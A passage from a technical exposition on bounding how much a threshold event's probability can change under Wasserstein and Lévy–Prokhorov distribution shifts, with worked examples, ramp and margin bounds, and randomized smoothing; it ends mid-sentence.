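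In the running example, the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 0.8, which has probability zero under P, so Q(A) approaches 0.0023 as the radius shrinks to zero. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound Q(A) at a radius of 0.05.

### Networks with constant 1, labels and accuracy

Building a network with Lipschitz constant 1 doesn't remove the jump, because the threshold comes after the network. If we divide the hazard score by √2, the network has L = 1 and the threshold becomes 0.566. The same inputs reach the threshold, so the probability of the event is unchanged under every Q. Retraining the network to have a flatter score may help if it puts A further from typical inputs, but the indicator still jumps at the boundary.

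A classifier's label has the same problem. The label is the class with the highest score (the argmax), so it changes where the two highest scores tie, and inputs on opposite sides of a tie can be arbitrarily close. Accuracy is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when the label is correct, so if all of P's mass lies next to a tie, an arbitrarily small shift can reduce accuracy from 100% to 0%. The decision of a program that brakes when the score reaches 0.8 also changes abruptly at that threshold.

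### The exact worst case

We can still calculate exactly how large the probability of A can become. Let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest input in A, which is 0 if x is already in A. For a closed event (one that includes its boundary, as "at least 0.8" does), Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derive

sup of Q(A) over the W1 ball = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λε + E_P[(1 − λ·dist(X, A))+],

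where (z)+ is z for positive z and 0 otherwise.

This is the general dual with f = 1_A. For each x, the dual uses the largest value of 1_A(x′) − λ d(x, x′) over all x′. For x outside A, Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, splits the maximization into two cases. If x′ is outside A, the indicator is 0, so the largest value is 0, reached at x′ = x. If x′ is in A, the indicator is 1, so the largest value is 1 − λ·dist(x, A), reached at the point of A nearest to x. The larger of the two is (1 − λ·dist(x, A))+. This formula also holds for x in A, where it and the largest value are both 1.

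As in the general dual, every λ gives a valid upper bound on Q(A). To see that some Q reaches the lowest of these bounds, think of ε as a transport budget. Each unit of mass moved into A raises Q(A) by the same amount, so the best plan moves the mass nearest to A first. Suppose it moves every input within distance u of A to the nearest point of A and leaves the rest where they are. We choose u so that the plan uses the whole budget:

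E_P[dist(X, A), counting only inputs within u of A] = ε.

Under the resulting distribution, the probability of A is P(dist(X, A) ≤ u). Setting λ = 1/u in the dual gives the same value, ε/u + P(dist(X, A) ≤ u) − ε/u, so the plan is optimal. As Blanchet and Murthy put it, the worst-case probability of A is the reference probability of a larger event, the event that X lies within u of A.

If P puts positive probability at exactly distance u from A, the budget may be enough to move only part of it. Gao and Kleywegt describe this case for a reference distribution made of samples. The worst-case plan moves whole samples into A, nearest first, until the remaining budget is too small for the next one, and then moves only part of that sample's mass. With 1,000 equally weighted samples and ε = 0.05, the distances moved can add up to at most 50. If the budget is large enough to move every sample into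 A, the worst-case probability is 1.

The threshold question in the first section was about scores above 0.8, which excludes the boundary. Gao and Kleywegt prove that excluding it doesn't change the worst-case probability, because moving mass slightly past the boundary adds almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance.

### The W1 calculation for the example

The event A is the half-plane x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8. An input whose coordinates sum to s < 0.8 is at Euclidean distance (0.8 − s)/√2 from A, by Xie's formula for the distance to a half-space. The centre of P, (0.2, 0.2), is therefore 0.283 from A. For a deep network, finding the nearest input in A is much harder, but a certified Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance.

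Let D = (0.8 − s)/√2. Under P, D is normal with mean 0.283 and standard deviation 0.1, and it is negative for inputs inside A. Moving every input with D between 0 and u to the boundary costs

0.283 × [Φ(b) − Φ(a)] − 0.1 × [φ(b) − φ(a)],

where a = −2.83, b = (u − 0.283)/0.1, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The table gives this cost for several values of u.

| Move every input within u | Resulting probability of A | Mean distance used |
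|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.0021 |
| 0.20 | 0.204 | 0.029 |
| 0.23 | 0.299 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.371 | 0.067 |

A budget of 0.05 is enough for u = 0.230, so the probability can rise from 0.0023 to 0.299. The dual gives the same answer, since with λ = 1/0.230 = 4.34 the first term is 4.34 × 0.05 = 0.217 and the second is 0.082, which sum to 0.299.

The worst-case plan moves every input with a score between 0.474 and 0.8 up to 0.8. These make up about 30% of all inputs and move by 0.168 on average. If every input is safe and the system raises an alarm at 0.8, its accuracy could fall from 99.8% to 70%.

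The probability can also fall to zero. Moving all the mass in A just outside it takes a mean distance of only about 0.00007, because most of that mass is close to the boundary.

### The same event in W2 and W∞ balls

For a W2 ball, the mean squared distance moved can be at most ε² = 0.0025. The best plan still moves the nearest inputs first, but long moves now use more of this allowance. Solving for u gives 0.176, and the worst-case probability is 0.143.

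In a W∞ ball, no input can move farther than ε = 0.05, so Y can be in A only if X was already within 0.05 of A. All of those inputs can move into A, so the worst-case probability is exactly P(D ≤ 0.05) = Φ(−2.33) = 0.0099.

The table shows the worst-case probability at smaller radii too. The reference probability is 0.0023.

| Radius | W1 ball | W2 ball | W∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0070 | 0.0029 | 0.0023 |
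| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.0055 | 0.0024 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.027 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.143 | 0.0099 |

In the W1 ball, a radius of 0.0001 is enough to triple the probability. Let p be the density of D at the boundary, here 0.073. For small u, moving every input within u of A into A shifts the distribution by a W1 distance of about pu²/2 and raises the probability by about pu. A shift of W1 distance ε can therefore raise the probability by about √(2pε). The square root has infinite slope at zero, so no bound of the form Cε can hold for every small ε, even though this P is smooth and has no mass on the boundary.

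For W2, the increase is proportional to ε^(2/3), which also has infinite slope at ε = 0. For W∞, the increase is about pε, so a finite constant exists for this P. But that constant depends on how densely P's mass lies near the boundary, which a Lipschitz constant doesn't measure.

The evidence for the radius therefore matters much more here than for the mean score. If each sensor's error is at most 0.035, then W∞ is at most 0.0495 and the probability stays below 0.010. If we know only that the mean distance moved is at most 0.05, the best possible upper bound on the probability is 0.299.

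### Why W1 balls expose rare events

A small Wasserstein shift can move inputs into an event A that is very unlikely under P, because the size of the shift depends on how far the inputs move. Let m be the mean distance from P's inputs to A, and suppose ε is at most m. Choose a share ε/m of the inputs at random and move each to the nearest point of A. The mean distance moved over all inputs is ε, and the probability of A is now at least ε/m. The worst-case probability of A under shifts of size up to ε is therefore at least ε/m, however small P(A) is.

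In the example it is 0.05/0.283 = 0.177. If P put all its mass at (0.2, 0.2), the event would have probability zero under P and a worst-case probability of exactly 0.177. Removing all the noise from the simulator would therefore reduce the worst case only from 0.299 to 0.177.

For a distant threshold, the worst-case probability can be many orders of magnitude larger than the reference probability. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability about 10^(−23), but within a W1 ball of radius 0.05 around its distribution, this probability can rise to about 0.007.

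A heavy-tailed distribution has tail probabilities that fall like a power of the threshold. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove that for any heavy-tailed reference whose tail probabilities fall faster than 1/x, the worst-case probability of exceeding a large threshold x is approximately ε/x under the ordinary distance on the line. A reference tail that falls like 1/x^10 therefore gives the same limiting worst case as one that falls like 1/x^2, even though it makes extreme values far rarer.

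Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, finds a similar effect for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share β of losses. A shift within a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε can raise CVaR by ε/β^(1/p). For a standard normal loss and β = 0.001, CVaR is about 3.4. A shift within a W1 ball of radius 0.05 can add 50 to it, while one within a W2 ball of the same radius can add 1.6. Deo shows that the increase grows relative to the reference CVaR as β shrinks, especially when the reference distribution has light tails. A simulator with a normal distribution therefore gives no protection against this increase, even though its tail probabilities are tiny.

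We can also calculate how small the radius must be to keep the probability of A at or below α. The probability stays within this limit exactly when moving the α share of inputs nearest to A into A would shift the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at least the radius. Inputs already in A count towards this share and move zero distance. Xie proves a version of this condition for reference distributions made of samples and expresses it with CVaR. For α = 0.01 in the running example, the radius can be at most 0.00023 for W1, 0.0029 for W2, and 0.050 for W∞. The W1 limit is about 200 times smaller than the radius of 0.05 used so far.

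## Bounding an event probability with a ramp or a margin

The exact worst-case probability of the event A depends on the distance from each input to A, which is hard to compute for a deep network. We can get an upper bound from a certified Lipschitz constant L and the distribution of the scores under P. The proof replaces the indicator of A with a function of finite slope. Unlike methods that add noise to the system, this leaves the network, the threshold and the event unchanged.

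### The ramp bound

Let c be the threshold, which is 0.8 in the example, and choose a width δ > 0. The ramp h is 0 for scores up to c − δ, rises linearly to 1 at c, and stays at 1 above that. For every Q in the W1 ball of radius ε,

Q(f ≥ c) ≤ E_Q[h(f)] ≤ E_P[h(f)] + Lε/δ.

The first inequality holds because the ramp is never below the indicator. The second holds because h has slope at most 1/δ, so h(f(x)) is (L/δ)-Lipschitz in x and the bound on an expected output applies.

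A wider ramp is less steep, which makes Lε/δ smaller, but it follows the indicator less closely because it gives weight to more inputs that score well below the threshold. The table shows both terms for the example, with L = √2 and ε = 0.05.

| Width δ | Mean of the ramp under P | Lε/δ | Bound on Q(f ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.471 | 0.485 |
| 0.33 | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.299 |
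| 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.141 | 0.381 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.088 | 0.588 |

Every width gives a valid bound, so we can use the smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the condition

E_P[c − f(X), counting only inputs that score between c − δ and c] = Lε.

At this width the bound equals P(f ≥ c − δ). In the example, δ is about 0.33 and the bound is about 0.30.

We can find this width from n sampled scores by sorting them. We take the scores below c from highest to lowest and add up their shortfalls, c − f, until the total reaches nLε. The ramp starts at the last score added.

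A million samples estimate P(f ≥ t) to within 0.0014 for all thresholds t at once, with 95% confidence, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The mean of the ramp is the average of P(f ≥ t) over thresholds from c − δ to c, so its error is also at most 0.0014. This bound holds even if we choose δ after looking at the samples.

For a lower bound, we apply the same argument to the complement, f < c. Its indicator lies below a ramp that falls from 1 at c to 0 at c + δ. Subtracting the resulting bound from 1 gives

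Q(f ≥ c) ≥ E_P[ramp rising from 0 at c to 1 at c + δ] − Lε/δ.

For the threshold 0.8, this lower bound is negative at every width. No positive lower bound is possible here, because a shift of this size can remove all the mass from A. The lower bound is more useful for likely events. For example, the score is at least 0.2 with probability 0.92 under P, and with the best width, about 0.24, the bound gives a probability of at least 0.40 under Q.

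### Where the ramp bound loses accuracy

The value 0.30 is the exact worst case from the distance calculation, and this is no coincidence. If x′ is in A, then f(x′) ≥ c, so the Lipschitz condition gives L × d(x, x′) ≥ c − f(x). Hence

dist(x, A) ≥ (c − f(x))+ / L.

Replacing dist(x, A) with its lower bound (c − f(x))+/L in the exact formula and setting λ = L/δ gives the ramp bound, so minimising over δ is the same as minimising over λ. The ramp bound can exceed the exact worst case only because (c − f(x))+/L may be smaller than the true distance.

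One possible reason is that L is too large. The bound depends on L and ε only through their product, so doubling L has the same effect as doubling the radius. The table uses three certified constants for the example network.

| Method | L | Best width | Bound on Q(f ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Norm product | 2.83 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

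The other possible reason is the network's shape. Even with the smallest valid L, the bound assumes the score can rise at its steepest slope all the way from f(x) to c. If all of P's mass is at (−0.5, −0.5), where the score is 0, the ramp bound is √2 × 0.05/0.8 = 0.088. But the network is flat around this point, and the true distance to A is 1.27, so the exact worst case is 0.05/1.27 = 0.039.

In this example, we can remove all the slack in the bound by applying the ramp to the sum s = x1 + x2 instead of the score. The events s ≥ 0.8 and f ≥ 0.8 are identical, and s also has Lipschitz constant √2. At (−0.5, −0.5) the sum is −1, which is 1.8 below the threshold, so the bound becomes √2 × 0.05/1.8 = 0.039. When a network's last step clips or squashes its output, it is therefore worth computing the bound both before and after that step and comparing the two.

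Any certified lower bound on dist(x, A), such as one from a local certificate, can replace (c − f(x))+/L, and the method can differ between inputs. The example network has slope zero within 0.707 of (−0.5, −0.5), so no input in A is closer than that, and the bound on the event's probability is 0.05/0.707 = 0.071.

For a W2 ball, the straight ramp still gives a valid bound, since the W2 ball lies inside the W1 ball, but a curved one does better:

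Q(f ≥ c) ≤ E_P[(1 − ((c − f(X))+/δ)²)+] + (Lε/δ)².

If f(Y) ≥ c, the squared distance from X to Y is at least ((c − f(X))+/L)², so the curve plus (L/δ)² times that squared distance is at least 1. Averaging over the optimal coupling gives the bound. The bound's best value on the example is 0.143, which again equals the exact worst case.

### The margin form

A simpler argument uses only one probability under P. If f(Y) ≥ c, then either f(X) was already at least c − δ, or the score rose by more than δ. A rise of more than δ requires a move longer than δ/L. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ε/(δ/L) = Lε/δ of the mass can move that far when the mean distance is ε. So

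Q(f ≥ c) ≤ P(f ≥ c − δ) + Lε/δ.

The margin bound is never better than the ramp bound at the same width, because it gives full weight to every input that scores between c − δ and c, while the ramp gives less weight to inputs whose scores are further from c. In the example, the best margin bound is about 0.42, at a width of 0.23. At the ramp's best width of 0.33, the margin bound is 0.52.

The margin form is still convenient, because verification tools such as that of Li, Chen and colleagues bound exactly this kind of probability. A few more such probabilities recover most of the ramp's advantage. We split the width into k equal steps and average P(f ≥ t) over the lower ends of the steps. This average is at least the mean of the ramp, so

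Q(f ≥ c) ≤ (1/k) × Σ P(f ≥ c − jδ/k) + Lε/δ, with j running from 1 to k.

With k = 1 this is the margin form. With k = 4 and δ = 0.33, it gives 0.34 on the example.

### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

Markov's inequality discards information when there is separate evidence about two kinds of movement, such as calibration drift and rare faults. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball represents both directly. It contains every distribution Q that can be coupled with P so that at most a share ρ of the mass moves further than r.

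Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that every distribution in the ball can be reached in two stages. First, all the mass moves a distance of at most r, which is a shift of at most r in W∞. Then a share of at most ρ moves any distance. The ball is a W∞ ball when ρ = 0 and becomes a total variation ball when r = 0, limiting how much mass may move but not how far.

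They also prove that a function with Lipschitz constant L maps this ball into the Lévy–Prokhorov ball around the output distribution with parameters Lr and ρ. For the outputs, the worst-case probability has a closed form, which gives

Q(f ≥ c) ≤ P(f ≥ c − Lr) + ρ.

By Markov's inequality, a W1 ball of radius ε lies inside the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = ε/r for every r. Setting r = δ/L gives the margin form.

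The improvement can be large when we know r and ρ. In the earlier example, drift of at most 0.03 and a fault in 0.4% of inputs together gave the W1 radius of 0.05, for which the worst-case probability is 0.30. Keeping them separate, with r = 0.03 and ρ = 0.004, gives

P(f ≥ 0.8 − 0.042) + 0.004 = 0.0057 + 0.004 = 0.0097.

This is about 30 times smaller and uses the same evidence. The W1 ball also contains shifts that move a third of the inputs by 0.15, and the evidence rules out those shifts.

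The share ρ is also easy to bound from paired records because it is a single probability. If the simulated and real inputs are more than 0.03 apart in 40 of 10,000 independent pairs, an exact binomial calculation gives ρ ≤ 0.0052 with 95% confidence, and the bound on the event's probability becomes 0.011. The calculation works in any dimension and needs no limit on how far the faulty inputs move. But we have to choose r before looking at the records, or correct for trying several values.

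Lévy–Prokhorov distance is also useful in training. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses it to analyse the test distribution produced when an attacker moves each input by a limited amount to raise the loss. This distribution stays in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.

### Prediction ranges under shift

Aolaritei and colleagues developed their results for conformal prediction, the method Guo uses to calibrate a radius. Given 1,000 past prediction errors, the standard method takes the 901st smallest as the limit to cover the next error with 90% probability.

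If the next error can come from any distribution in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball around that of the past errors, both parameters raise the limit. The share ρ raises the position in the sorted list, and the distance r adds a fixed amount:

worst-case quantile at level β = (quantile at level β + ρ under P) + r.

Here r is in the same units as the error. With ρ = 0.02 and the paper's finite-sample correction, the limit is r plus the 922nd smallest past error. If ρ is at least the allowed miss rate of 0.1, the fault alone can cause misses at that rate, so no finite limit works for unbounded errors.

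To start from a shift in the inputs, we need a Lipschitz constant for the error as a function of the input and its label. This constant needs its own certificate, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded space may not be Lipschitz. For example, √x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0. Aolaritei and colleagues incorrectly describe the Lipschitz condition as trivially satisfied for continuous functions on such spaces. They report valid coverage in tests on three image datasets, one of which, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs, contains real distribution shifts.

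Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use these prediction ranges to plan a vehicle's path among other moving agents. A generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for the conditions the vehicle currently observes. The planner sets a limit on the errors and keeps the vehicle clear of every position the other agents could occupy within that limit. The method enlarges the limit by a W∞ radius to cover the difference between synthetic and real errors.

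The tests used a simulator with two other agents and ten shifted environments, with a coverage target of 90%. When the vehicle planned its whole path once at the start, calibrating on a single old distribution led to frequent safety violations. Calibrating on synthetic errors without the extra radius also led to violations. With the extra radius, the planner kept the target coverage and near-perfect safety in every environment.

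These experimental results are encouraging, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to one of the two versions with a radius. That version uses a bound on W2 as its W∞ radius, although W∞ can be much larger than W2. The W2 bound also contains a Lipschitz constant that Rahaman and colleagues estimated from sampled pairs, and the estimate may be too low.

A certified W2 bound could still be used to define a Lévy–Prokhorov ball. If W2 is at most 0.05, at most a share (0.05/r)² of the mass moves further than r. Limiting this share to 5% requires an r of 0.224. The planner would then have to add 0.224 instead of 0.05 to the limit and take a quantile 5 percentage points higher.

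### Reachable sets

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* uses the margin form for whole trajectories. The method fits a region to N sampled trajectories after allowing each one to move by up to R. It then counts the trajectories that reach or cross the region's boundary under such a perturbation. A theorem converts this count into a limit v on the probability that a new trajectory could leave the region if moved by up to R. For every distribution in a W1 ball of radius μ, the probability of leaving the region is then at most

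v + μ/R.

As in the margin form, at most a share μ/R of the mass can move further than R. Campi, Caré and colleagues (2025) derive this step for sample-based decisions in general in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*.

The term μ/R is large unless R is many times μ. The paper's simulation of a shifted system used μ = 0.0243. With R = 0.03 in the same metric, μ/R would be 0.81. Reducing it to 0.1 requires R = 0.243, so the region must contain much larger perturbations. In the simulation, the observed rate of leaving the region stayed below the bound for all three region shapes tested.

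The ramp could tighten this result. For a fixed region, let v(r) be the probability that a trajectory could leave it after a move of up to r. The average of v(r) over r from 0 to R can replace v(R), for the same reason an average over thresholds can replace P(f ≥ c − δ).

### The density form

Sometimes all we know about the scores under P is a limit C on their probability density. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, a survey of techniques for bounding the error when one distribution approximates another, proves a bound for this case. In the notation used here, it is

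|Q(f ≥ c) − P(f ≥ c)| ≤ √(2CLε) for every threshold c.

The proof uses the ramp. Applying f to both inputs of a coupling shows that the score distributions under P and Q are within Lε of each other in W1. The ramp exceeds the indicator only for scores between c − δ and c, by an amount that falls from 1 to 0 over this interval. The area of this triangle is δ/2, so the mean excess under P is at most Cδ/2. Hence

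Q(f ≥ c) ≤ P(f ≥ c) + Cδ/2 + Lε/δ.

As δ grows, Cδ/2 increases and Lε/δ decreases. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = √(2Lε/C). Each term is then √(CLε/2), and their sum, √(2CLε), is Ross's bound. A ramp just above c gives the same bound for a fall in the probability.

In the example, the sum s has a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.141, so its density is at most C = 2.82. The best width is √(2 × 0.0707/2.82) = 0.22, and the probability of exceeding 0.8 can change by at most 0.63. This bound is twice the exact worst case, because 2.82 is the density at s = 0.4, far from the threshold.

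The proof only uses the density between c − δ and c. At δ = 0.21 the density there is at most 1.14, and the bound on the probability under Q falls to

0.0023 + 1.14 × 0.21/2 + 0.0707/0.21 ≈ 0.46.

The difference is greater for small radii. At ε = 0.0001, the global density gives a possible rise of 0.028, while the exact worst-case rise is 0.0047. With the density at the threshold, 0.052, the formula gives 0.0038, which is close to the exact value but isn't a valid bound because the density is higher just below the threshold.

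Without more information about P, Ross's bound can't be improved. Suppose P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and f(x) = x, so C = L = 1. Moving all the mass between ½ − u and ½ up to ½ raises the probability of a score of at least ½ by u. The mean distance moved is u²/2, so the bound is √(2 × u²/2), which is also u.

For a particular shift, however, this bound can be far too pessimistic. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, give the central limit theorem as an example. The standardised sum of n independent terms approaches a normal distribution in W1 at a rate of 1/√n, and its event probabilities converge at the same rate. Converting the W1 bound into a bound on probabilities gives a rate of only n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the converted bound is 0.1, while the true rate gives 0.01.

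### When the density has no limit

The density form may not apply to a ReLU network, even when the inputs have a smooth density. The example's score equals exactly 0 with probability 0.0023 under P, so its distribution has no density there and no finite C exists. That is why the calculation above used s. If P were centred at (−0.5, −0.5) with the same standard deviation, the score would almost always be 0. Deep ReLU networks can also give a single score positive probability wherever enough neurons are off to make the output constant.

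Sampling can't certify C either. A histogram may miss a narrow spike in the density, just as sampled gradients may miss a steep region. The ramp bound avoids this problem because it needs only the mean of a function between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. An engineer who can sample from P therefore has little reason to use the density form. It is more useful in theoretical work, where P belongs to a known family of distributions with a known bound on its density.

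Gaunt and Li extend the density form to some densities that rise without limit. Suppose the density near a point y₀ is at most A|y − y₀|^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. An interval of width δ then holds a probability of at most order δ^(1−a), instead of δ. Balancing this against Lε/δ gives a bound of order

(Lε)^((1−a)/(2−a)).

The exponent is ½ when a = 0, as before, and falls to ⅓ when a = ½. The a = ½ case arises when a smooth score has a flat minimum. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the score is x², the score's density is 1/(2√y), which is infinite at 0. For Lε = 0.001, Gaunt and Li's formula then limits the change in any threshold probability to 0.25, compared with 0.045 for a density of at most 1. If the density grows only logarithmically, the rate is still a square root, up to a logarithmic factor.

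They also cover cases where we know only that the means of smoother functions are close. If the means are close for functions whose derivatives up to order m are bounded, the exponent for a bounded density is 1/(m + 1). They expect this exponent to be the best possible but report no example that confirms it. The uniform distribution above confirms it for m = 1, where the exponent is ½.

### Several outputs

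Gaunt and Li bound the change in the probability that several outputs all stay below their respective thresholds. If the joint density is bounded, their bound again scales with the square root of the Wasserstein distance. However, the constant is not explicit and may depend on the number of outputs, so the result can't be used to certify a numerical bound.

Normal outputs are an exception. Nazarov's inequality, which they quote, limits how much this probability can grow when all the thresholds rise by α. For k outputs with standard deviations of at least σ, the limit is

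(α/σ) × (√(2 ln k) + 2).

The factor in brackets can therefore replace Cσ in the ramp argument. It is 4.1 for ten outputs and 5.7 for a thousand, so the bound on the change grows by only about 17%. The bound is still loose. For ten outputs with σ = 0.141 and L = √2, it is vacuous at ε = 0.05 and about 0.09 at ε = 0.0001. It also assumes normally distributed outputs, which few networks have.

We can usually reduce several outputs to one. Suppose a system raises an alarm when any score f_j reaches its threshold c_j. Let g be the largest of the differences f_j − c_j. The alarm is then the event g ≥ 0, and the Lipschitz constant of g is at most the largest of the scores' Lipschitz constants. The ramp bound applies to g for any number of outputs and any joint distribution. If the alarm instead requires every score to reach its threshold, g is the smallest of the differences.

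## Adding noise or softening the decision

The ramp bound softens the threshold only in the proof, so its result holds for the system as built. An engineer can instead soften the decision itself by adding random noise to the score or the input. The probability of an alarm then changes gradually with the input, so the bound on a mean applies to it directly.

This repair changes the system, and the certificate covers only the changed system. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which made the method popular for image classifiers, points out that the smoothed classifier is not a neural network, although it uses one. In the running example, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the score gives a certified alarm probability of at most 0.19 for every Q in the W1 ball of radius 0.05. The original system's alarm probability can reach 0.299 in the same ball,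 so the 0.19 bound does not hold for it.

The noisy certificate gives only a weak bound for the original system. Whenever the score is at least 0.8, the noisy system raises an alarm with probability at least ½, so the original alarm probability is at most twice the noisy one. The resulting bound here is 0.38, which is looser than the 0.30 from the ramp.

Another limitation is that noise can soften only decisions that the engineer controls. Adding noise to a collision alarm, for example, does not make the probability of a collision a smooth function of the input.

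### A noisy threshold

Suppose the system raises an alarm when f(x) + τZ ≥ c, where Z is a fresh standard normal number for each input. For a given x, the probability of an alarm is Φ((f(x) − c)/τ). The steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so this probability has Lipschitz constant L/(τ√(2π)) in the input. For every Q in the W1 ball,

alarm probability under Q ≤ alarm probability under P + Lε/(τ√(2π)).

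The table gives both terms for the example, with L = √2, ε = 0.05 and c = 0.8. The last column gives the exact worst case for the noisy system, computed from the dual for expected outputs.

| Noise τ | Alarm probability under P | Lε/(τ√(2π)) | Bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | infinite | vacuous | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.282 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
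| 0.3 | 0.114 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.056 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

More noise makes the alarm less sensitive to the shift but causes more false alarms under P. At τ = 0.1, the bound is barely below the 0.30 that the ramp gives for the unmodified system. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the bound to 0.21, but one ordinary input in nine then sets off the alarm, and the exact worst case doesn't improve. The bound is lowest near τ = 0.2.

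The noise also causes missed alarms. An input with the highest possible score, 1, raises the alarm 98% of the time with τ = 0.1 but only 75% of the time with τ = 0.3. If the alarm is meant to catch hazards, missing a quarter of the worst ones is a serious drawback of the larger τ, even though it gives a better certificate.

The bound also depends on the shape of the noise. The Lipschitz constant is L times the peak of the noise's density, and uniform noise has the lowest peak for a given standard deviation. With standard deviation 0.2, it covers an interval of width 0.69, so the second term of the bound is 0.0707/0.69 = 0.10. The alarm probability under P is 0.049, which makes the bound 0.15, compared with 0.19 for normal noise.

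In a W∞ ball, noise raises the example's worst case, from 0.010 to 0.029 with τ = 0.1, because many inputs that could not reach the threshold by moving 0.05 now reach it by chance. A noisy threshold helps against shifts that move a few inputs a long way or that stop just past the threshold.

### Noise on the input

A noisy threshold still needs a certified L. Noise on the input doesn't. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the indicator of an alarm, and let

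h̄(x) = E[h(x + σZ)],

where Z now has an independent standard normal entry for each coordinate. Then h̄ has Lipschitz constant 1/(σ√(2π)) under Euclidean distance, whatever the network and however many inputs it has.

To prove this, take two inputs x and y at distance t, and let p_x and p_y be the densities of their noisy versions. The difference h̄(x) − h̄(y) is the integral of h × (p_x − p_y). Since h is at most 1 where p_x is larger and at least 0 where p_y is larger, this integral is at most the integral of p_x − p_y over the points where p_x is larger. Those are the points closer to x than to y. Only the noise along the line from x to y affects which side a point falls on, so the integral equals

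Φ(t/2σ) − Φ(−t/2σ).

This is the probability that a standard normal variable falls in an interval of length t/σ. The standard normal density is at most 1/√(2π), so the probability is at most t/(σ√(2π)).

No smaller constant works for every h. If h is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, h̄ has exactly this slope at the plane.

In the example, noise with σ = 0.141 on each reading adds noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the sum, so it reproduces the τ = 0.2 row of the table. For a deep network, the two methods need very different amounts of noise. Suppose a shift of 0.05 should change an event's probability by at most 0.1 in the 25-layer network whose best certified constant was 7.95. Input noise needs only σ = 0.2, while a noisy threshold needs τ = 1.6, which is larger than the entire range of a score between 0 and 1.

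We can also add the noise in a middle layer, as *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does for a classifier that works from a latent representation of the image. The certificate then applies to movements in the latent space. If the layers before the noise have Lipschitz constant A, the constant with respect to the original input is A/(σ√(2π)), so only those layers need a certified constant.

### Why some papers state twice the constant

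Several papers give √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ in place of 0.40/σ. The larger figure comes from differentiating h̄. Its slope in a unit direction u is

E[h(x + σZ) × (u·Z)]/σ.

The bound |h| ≤ 1 alone gives a slope of at most E|u·Z|/σ = √(2/π)/σ. Because u·Z has mean zero, we can replace h with h − ½ without changing the slope. Since |h − ½| ≤ ½, this halves the bound. The larger constant is tight for functions between −1 and 1, but for probabilities it is valid but loose.

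*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes this factor of two relative to the derivation in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). It also gives a smaller constant for a function that is already Lipschitz. For values between 0 and 1, the constant is

L × erf(1/(2√2 × Lσ)),

where erf is the error function, for which erf(z/√2) = Φ(z) − Φ(−z). This is never above L or 1/(σ√(2π)). For the example's mean score with σ = 0.5, those two constants are 1.41 and 0.80, and the formula gives 0.74. An indicator has no finite L, so for an event probability the formula brings no gain.

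### The total variation form

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Two point masses a hair apart have total variation distance 1, the largest possible. Adding noise removes this sensitivity. Let P_σ and Q_σ be the distributions of the inputs after adding normal noise. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, prove that

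TV(P_σ, Q_σ) ≤ W1(P, Q)/(σ√(2π)).

This is the Lipschitz result for h̄ applied to every indicator at once. With W1 = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the probability of any event that depends on the noisy input changes by at most 0.1. The bound holds for every threshold, network and later step of the program, provided the later steps depend on the input only through its noisy version.

Total variation also has two conventions. *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (2024) bounds the same distance for more general noise, but defines it with test functions between −1 and 1. This doubles every value, so the paper's constant must be halved before it is compared with Polyanskiy and Wu's.

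### A vote brings the jump back

The usual smoothed classifier doesn't return one noisy decision. It evaluates the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, the vote can't change while the input moves by less than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

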